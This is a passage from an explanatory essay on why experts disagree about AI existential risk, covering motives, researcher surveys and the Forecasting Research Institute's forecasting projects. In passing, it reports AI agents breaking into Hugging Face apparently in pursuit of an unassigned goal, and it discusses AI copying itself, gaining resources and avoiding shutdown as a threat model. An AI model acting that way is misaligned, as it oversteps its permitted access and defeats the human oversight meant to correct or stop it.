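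The distinction doesn't settle which action is cautious, though. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results secret, but in the same year, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, he drafted the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that helped start the American bomb programme. People at AI companies give a similar reason for carrying on, which is that China or a less careful competitor might get there first. Bengio rejects that reason in his 2026 letter, arguing that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. Holding back and carrying on are precautions against different dangers, and the choice between them depends on which danger is larger.

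### Explanations by motive

Bengio suspects that confirmation bias and self-serving bias affect people on all sides, including himself. LeCun mainly questions the motives of people who worry about AI risk. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and he linked Amodei to effective altruism partly through Amodei's sister Daniela, who is married to Holden Karnofsky. Amodei denies being an adherent. Mitchell told The Hub that some AI researchers believe their own speculations too strongly because they want their work to matter, and that it is "great marketing" to call your product powerful enough to destroy humanity. On the other side, von Wendt wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or due to his job at Meta.

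Experiments on experts give Bengio's suspicion some support. In a 1993 study by Jonathan Koehler, scientists rated research reports on a disputed subject as better science when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Parapsychologists and their critics both did this. The bias was smaller when he asked about specific features, such as whether the randomisation was adequate, than when he asked for an overall verdict. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2016 that professional training can help. American judges with opposed political outlooks largely agreed on legal problems that divided the public along political lines, but they were as divided as everyone else over risks such as climate change. Expertise seems to protect people from this bias on the questions they were trained to answer, and nobody has practice judging the risk from superintelligence.

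Neither study concerned AI researchers, and a general tendency does not establish what motivated any particular person. The commentator joshdmay, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, thinks anxiety and anger lead intellectuals to seize on bad arguments against AI, and calls this "classic motivated reasoning". He may be right about some of them. But the same argument could be made about engineers who love their work, and Bengio has written more or less that about himself.

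Even a proven motive would not show that a belief is false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious, and a scientist then says that it is. If the scientist would say so 80% of the time when the danger is serious and 20% of the time when it isn't, the listener should move to 80%. Now suppose the listener learns that the scientist's income depends on the danger, and that he would have said the same thing whatever the facts were. The scientist's statement is then no longer evidence either way, so the listener should return to 50%, not drop to 20%.

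Motives are also too easy to find. LeCun's company will do better if investors come to doubt language models. Bengio's LawZero depends on governments that think the danger is real. Before 2023, Bengio and Hinton had a motive to think their life's work harmless. Critics disagree about which motive to allege. Mitchell thought warnings of extinction were good marketing for AI companies, while LeCun called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Calling Amodei deluded implies that he believes what he says, whereas accusing him of merely advertising does not.

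Statements against the speaker's interest deserve a little more weight. Hinton and Bengio both cast doubt on the value of their own careers. LeCun called language models intrinsically unsafe while he worked for Meta, which was building them. None of this proves much, because people can enjoy the attention a surprising confession brings.

Motives matter most when listeners have to take someone's word for something, as when a company reports on an accident in its own laboratory. They matter much less for an argument that anyone can inspect, such as the one about subgoals. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records can determine whether the agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a goal that nobody gave them, and they don't need to judge LeCun's investments or Amodei's state of mind to do so.

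## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about risk and about each other

Roman Yampolskiy has put P(doom) at 99%, and Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. Most AI researchers never sign an open letter or debate in public, so public disputes are poor evidence of how divided the field is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed less famous experts to find out why estimates differ so widely.

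### What most researchers expect

The best-known survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. In one question, they asked respondents to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to estimate how likely various long-run outcomes for humanity would be.

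The median probability given for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. About 62% of respondents gave less than 10%, 28% gave between 10% and 25%, and 10% gave 25% or more. These shares fall off gradually and don't suggest two separate camps. Many respondents were also unsure themselves. About 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% put the chance of an extremely bad one at 5% or more.

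AI Impacts had run a smaller survey in 2022, so the open letters of 2023 appeared between the two. On a question about extinction that both surveys included, the median was 5% each time, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread, was 22 percentage points in 2022 and 23 in 2023. These figures show no sign that researchers' views moved further apart during the year of the letters, though only 149 people answered the question in 2022, so a modest shift could have gone unnoticed.

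In 2025 a team at University College London seemed to get a very different result when it asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 written answers by hand for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose headline continues, "Our survey suggests not". Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%.

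The London survey shows that AI researchers rarely mention extinction first, but it can't show how many of them dismiss it, because a person's greatest worry is not their only one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well name misinformation instead, since they can already see it. Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had similar priorities. Of the eleven worrying scenarios they were asked about, the spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

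The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, economists, and people in industry and policy. It also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute wanted to map the full range of opinion, which little earlier work had done systematically.

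In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

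| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Two people could agree on every number in this table and still differ fivefold in their estimates of the risk this century, if one expects slow progress and the other rapid progress. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one happened, which is a much narrower crux than whether AI is dangerous.

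When the panel was not told which scenario to assume, the experts' estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts these with a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades, an estimate it attributes to Dario Amodei. The estimates that newspapers report often differ greatly from the typical expert's.

LEAP asks the same people the same question more than once, so it can also show whether opinions are moving apart. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part both times. The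 experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Opinions on this question were converging, but nine months is a short time, and people who agree about how important AI will be can still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

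### The dispute over wording and response rates

These surveys differ in what they asked and in how many people ignored them.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 published AI researchers | 15% | Probabilities and dates |
| Field | 111 experts, mostly academics | about 10% | Agreement with nine statements |
| Karanam | over 4,000 AI researchers | not stated | Greatest worry, in their own words |
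| LEAP | a standing panel | does not apply | Probabilities and dates, monthly |

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, received the AI Impacts survey in 2023 but declined to answer it after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required him to assume that someone will build a machine that outperforms people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion, and he wanted funders to pay for careful analysis of each risk instead. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

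Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people thought.

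The survey's results weaken one of Dietterich's objections. The survey included three other questions about extinction, without the assumption he disliked. One was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was again 5%, and the mean was 16%, compared with 9% on the question that included the assumption. So the assumption probably didn't produce the alarming number.

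Dietterich's broader complaint, that respondents were guessing, has more support. Another version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the median for this version was 10%, twice the median for the broader version. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the two medians cannot both be good estimates.

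Answers about dates depended just as much on how the question was asked. Respondents asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI gave answers averaging 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw the odds of some other rare events. Estimates that vary this much with the question shouldn't be treated as measurements.

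Low response rates matter if the people who reply have different opinions from those who don't. Suppose researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer the AI Impacts survey as everyone else. They made up 38% of the respondents. Halving the 38% to correct for this gives 19 ÷ (19 + 62), so their true share of the field would be about 23%. Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a vague invitation and a $50 reward, which attracts people whatever their opinions. They looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

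Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she ignores most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that other busy senior people would do the same. She also objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Offering a reward for responding could not fix that, because ethics researchers who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

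An extreme case of self-selection comes from an event on AI risk at Harvard University. The organisers gave the audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% before the event began. The mean among AI researchers had been 16.2%. The populations, wording and dates all differed, but it is unsurprising that people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are worried about it.

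LEAP also had trouble with wording. Early on, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each best matched what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Readers of the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

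### Whether the sceptics are uninformed

Field asked respondents for their reasons as well as their conclusions. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that funded the research. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the programme.

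Respondents who thought future AI would be a tool without goals of its own also tended to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Those who expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control were more likely to say that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views.

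The two clusters are groups of beliefs, not people. While 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the results table), 43% said such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but describing the debate as one between doomers and deniers leaves out the people who hold both. The standard deviations for the nine statements ranged from 1.03 to 1.32 on a five-point scale. An even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would have produced a standard deviation of 2, so the results rule out a split between the extremes, though not a milder one between "agree" and "disagree".

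The results on respondents' knowledge of safety concepts attracted the most attention. Safety researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for Bengio's argument that almost any goal leads to self-preservation as a subgoal. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21% had heard of it.) The less respondents knew about the idea, the more likely they were to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with *scalable oversight*, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

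Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. But scepticism could just as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people who heard the argument once and found it silly have little reason to read more, while people who are already worried read about AI risk and learn the vocabulary. Grace and colleagues similarly noticed that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. Either explanation could account for that pattern too.

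The way Field recruited people may also have created much of the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and saying that risks are overstated. That correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that risks are overstated, where 1 is strong disagreement, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. They presumably also knew the term well. If they scored about two and a half points higher than the others on the 0-to-4 familiarity scale, they could account for the whole correlation. Recalculating it without them would be an easy check.

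Field ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance explains low concern. Respondents read one of four passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. If ignorance keeps people calm, the warnings should have worried them, but concern rose only slightly, not by enough to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the ignorance explanation, because only 87 people reached this stage and reading a short passage is not the same as knowing the literature.

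Respondents could also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half (51%) expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, so at least 14% accepted the main claim of instrumental convergence while barely knowing the term. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar than others with standard machine-learning concepts. Both sides can therefore find some support in this survey for calling the other ignorant.

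### What researchers think their colleagues think

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed their fellow researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). Respondents said whether they agreed with statements about NLP, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges such as 40–60%. The difference between the true percentage and the average guess is a *perception gap*.

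| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks (standard tests) | 88% | 65% |

Researchers were arguing fiercely about scaling at the time. On average, they guessed that nearly half the field trusted in scale alone, when only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues describe how such errors can do harm. A young researcher may avoid a topic they think is important because they expect reviewers to dislike it, and others may write pages defending a view that nearly everyone already holds.

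All three guesses are too close to 50%, where people tend to guess when they have no idea. Many respondents may simply not have known what their colleagues thought, rather than having been misled by loud voices on Twitter. Only 11% correctly guessed that more than 80% of the field wanted to draw more on other sciences. People who were completely confident in their guesses were wrong by 20.9 percentage points on average, a little more than those who were only slightly confident.

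The 327 respondents made up about 5% of the target group, and academics and Americans were probably overrepresented. If the guesses were right about the field but the sample was unusual, this could create false gaps between the guesses and respondents' actual views. It doesn't explain the gap on neighbouring sciences, because 68% of respondents in industry agreed with that statement, which is lower than the share in universities but well above the average guess of 53%.

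Respondents guessed their colleagues' views more accurately on AGI. Some 58% thought it should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the guesses were divided in much the same way. 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, including 46% of women and 53% of people from underrepresented minorities. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the view that only people who never face discrimination fear catastrophe.

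The survey also gave little evidence that respondents divide into opposing camps. Michael and colleagues used a statistical method to find sets of answers that vary together. The strongest pattern, enthusiasm for scaling, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation. Concern about fast progress towards AGI was a separate pattern, which accounted for 5.5%. Knowing what someone thinks about scaling therefore gives little idea of their other opinions.

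Nobody appears to have repeated this exercise for opinions about AI risk. The 2023 AI Impacts survey came closest. It asked 671 people about other people's views, and about 55% said that concerns about future risks from AI are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. But the question did not specify whose concerns, and respondents did not have to guess a figure that anyone could check. LEAP asks panellists to forecast the panel's future verdicts on AI progress, not to guess what the other side believes now. So nobody knows whether safety researchers overestimate how many of their colleagues find them ridiculous, or whether sceptics overestimate how many of those worried about AI think doom is certain. Adding two questions to an existing survey would be enough to find out.

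### Asking opponents before answering them

Because of the perception gap, researchers should find out what their opponents believe before answering them. This takes little effort, and Field's results show how it could change an argument. Only 17% of respondents thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected that claim more firmly than academics did. A safety researcher who defends the field's right to exist is therefore answering an objection that few people make. The claim that catastrophic risks are overstated has far more support, so the researcher's time would be better spent on evidence about the size of the risk.

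The same advice applies to some sceptics. One of Field's respondents named as the top misconception about catastrophic risk the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many films. Refuting that idea doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which doesn't require consciousness or malice. Dietterich did better, since he read the AI Impacts questions before he rejected them. His two objections were specific enough for other people to test, and one turned out weaker than the other.

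Surveys describe groups, however, and an individual researcher may hold none of the typical views. In an argument, it is safer to restate the other person's position in one's own words and ask whether they accept the description. Surveys also collect more conclusions than reasons, which is why the Forecasting Research Institute had earlier paid sceptics and worried experts to spend weeks questioning each other. The share of researchers who hold a view is weak evidence that the view is true, particularly when a small change in a question's wording can double their estimate of the risk.

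## The forecasting project that asked sceptics and worried experts to persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects to test whether people who disagree about AI risk would come closer to agreeing if they argued for weeks or months. Surveys don't test this because respondents answer without debating each other.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and others experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the rewards to encourage accurate forecasts and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster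 put it at 0.38%.

To explain the results, the blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute designed its next project partly to test these complaints.

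### Eight weeks of paid argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report on an adversarial collaboration between 22 people in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved the experts among them.

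The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when it became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

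Part of that difference was deliberate. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and arranged three sessions where they could question experts on AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for worry would persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptics' case would persuade the worried experts.

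All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. During the project, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants.

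Even this small convergence had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments or the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, or were likely to regulate it. One of the three gave the median estimate both times, so the group's median fell from 25% to 20% because that person changed their mind. Another of the three went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the group's total fall.

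A few participants said the discussions had changed their estimates. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after deciding that AI might take control without killing everyone soon afterwards. A sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly because they now thought an AI with no connection to humans at all was more likely. But GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project began, and there was no comparison group of similar people who followed the same news without talking to opponents, so nobody can say how far the estimates would have moved anyway.

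### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The groups might not have engaged with each other properly, might expect different things by 2030, might expect different things in the longer run, or might differ in outlook on matters well beyond AI.

To test for poor engagement, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did, saying that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. The sceptics likewise listed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on companies to be careless as reasons for concern. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, pointed out that the concerned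 group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, which the sceptics left out when they described the concerned group's case.

Listing an opponent's arguments is also a fairly easy test of understanding. The organisers did not ask the groups whether they felt understood by each other, and some participants commented that they had been misunderstood. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

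The two groups got on reasonably well. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Blake, a sceptic (all names are aliases), was asked for the other side's best arguments and wrote one in an opponent's voice, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". People whose estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 200 could evidently work together for two months without much hostility, at least when they had been selected for their ability to do so.

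### How to measure a crux

The project's main task was to find events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. The organisers needed a measure of how much each event mattered so that they could compare them.

Call the catastrophe U and the event C. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is an average of the estimates they would hold if C happened and if it didn't, weighted by how likely each is:

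P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Suppose that Nina, an invented forecaster, puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain safety test will go badly by 2030, and says she would then raise her estimate to 35%. Those three numbers determine what she should think if the test does not go badly:

P(U given not C) = (0.20 − 0.25 × 0.35) ÷ 0.75 = 0.15

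She would go up by 15 points or down by 5. Her expected estimate after the test is 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%, exactly what it is now. This is always so, because anyone who expects to be more worried in 2030 has reason to be more worried today. The useful quantity is the expected size of the change, whichever way it goes:

0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points

A more dramatic event can be a worse crux. Suppose Nina thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill thousands of people by 2030. If it happens, her risk estimate would rise from 20% to 80%, but if it doesn't, her estimate would fall only to 19.4%. The expected change is just 1.2 percentage points, because she is already nearly sure it won't happen.

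Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this, which they call the *value of information*. They did so because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. For an old estimate p and a new estimate q, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two possible outcomes, again weighted by their probabilities. It is expressed as a percentage of what the forecaster would gain from an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen. Nina's safety test scores 4.3% on this scale and her rarer event 1.7%. A question scores zero if neither answer would change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. In a real case from the project's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance of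 a yes to a question about AI-based cyberattacks and put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whatever the answer.

The project also measured how much the answer to a question should change the gap between two people's forecasts, because a question can matter to both people without bringing them closer together. In one example, Blake's forecast was 0.2% and that of Yael, a concerned participant, was 22.9%. The event they considered was METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group concluding by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

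| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Estimate if the event happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance of the event | 15% | 31.5% | |

Combining Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the event gives about 22%. The expected gap between them after learning whether it happens is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or 21.6 points, about one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale, learning the answer would remove an expected 5.35% of their disagreement. Blake and Yael are the middle pair of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, and only a quick version of the same question did better for the typical pair.

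### The strongest cruxes and where they stand

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and spent about an hour on each of four. The table gives each group's median answers to some of these questions. Each median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row need not satisfy the formula above.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / no: concerned | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
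|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or similar finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
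| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

Both groups would learn most if people they already agreed with changed their minds. The median sceptic would not move at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried, and this question would widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were not simply deferring to friends, because people whose reasoning you trust have probably seen something important if they change their minds. But the result also resembles the mistrust in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

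Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Faster American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems and a partisan split over AI would not have changed the median estimate in either group. On a question with a later deadline, the concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight of lower risk, and four of neither. People could therefore argue about whether explosive growth is coming without noticing that they disagree about what it would mean for risk.

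By late 2026, one of the questions in the table appears to have an answer. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems that David Hilbert listed in 1900, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. Formally, a panel has to agree that AI supplied the key pieces. Few people in either group had expected such a result, though the sceptics had thought it more likely than the concerned group did. By their own figures from 2023, it should leave both groups' views roughly unchanged and do almost nothing to settle their dispute.

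The METR question runs until the end of 2030, and only a "yes" can settle it sooner. Most of the expected narrowing of the disagreement comes from a "no", which would reassure people like Yael, while a "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is relevant but does not meet the conditions by itself, because an evaluator has to conclude that AI has all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong also found the wording ambiguous. To "avoid being deactivated", an AI might only need to rent space for copies of itself from several cloud companies, or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which is much harder. Two people could therefore see the same test result in 2030 and disagree about whether the answer was "yes".

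### The long run and the burden of proof

Forecasts of events by 2030 explained little of the disagreement, but longer forecasts explained more. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100; the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

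The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

These are medians too, so the columns need not add up. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) stresses that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That agreement means little, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000 and the groups still disagree about this century. It is more striking that the sceptics, whose median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12%, saw a 7.6% chance that AI would do enormous damage before 2100. Some of them objected to the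 label "sceptic", and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to how the groups reason about any unfamiliar future. Teshi, a concerned participant, said that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and multiply those. With four items at 50% each, the sceptic gets 0.5⁴, or about a 6% chance of extinction. The concerned participant gets about a 6% chance of survival, and so a 94% chance of extinction. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, assuming the steps are independent, and estimating each probability more carefully won't resolve their disagreement. They need to discuss why one treats survival as the default and the other extinction.

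Rosenberg and colleagues also say the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this is a difference of worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects. If its members trust long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who expects more of the same. The project tested neither suggestion. It could have started by giving both groups a dispute on another subject, such as nuclear war or economic growth.

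### How far to trust the estimates

Each group had only eleven people, so most of the rankings of cruxes are unreliable. Rosenberg and colleagues checked them by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven at random from the participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. A few top questions stayed near the top, but the order of most others was largely noise. The project also left out people whose views fell between those of the two groups. Most of the published AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues put the chance of an extremely bad outcome between the two groups' medians or close to them, and the project did not test how such people would respond to either side.

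Participants' statements about what would change their minds were also unreliable. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. Concerned participants' median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour, so the same event went from raising their estimate to lowering it. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

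Another reader objected that the project's definition of catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he had in mind. He argued that AI could take permanent control of the world while leaving many people alive and the economy growing. The organisers answered that they had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and that the medians were 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics. That is good evidence that the groups weren't only arguing about a few survivors, but it doesn't cover a takeover in which most people live.

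Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, and a catastrophe could leave nobody to score it. The near-term questions from the 2022 tournament are the best substitute so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 of these questions that had answers by mid-2025, and superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall.

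The two groups differed more in accuracy on AI. According to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, while experts had assigned 24.6%. The median superforecaster had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

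This is a reason to give the sceptics' timelines less weight, but only a weak reason to accept the experts' estimates of extinction. The answers to the AI questions are probably correlated, since one unexpectedly good method can improve results on many tests at once. The sceptics in the later project also already expected very capable AI this century, but doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to. Scores on mathematics tests are little evidence on either point.

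### What psychologists have learned from working with opponents

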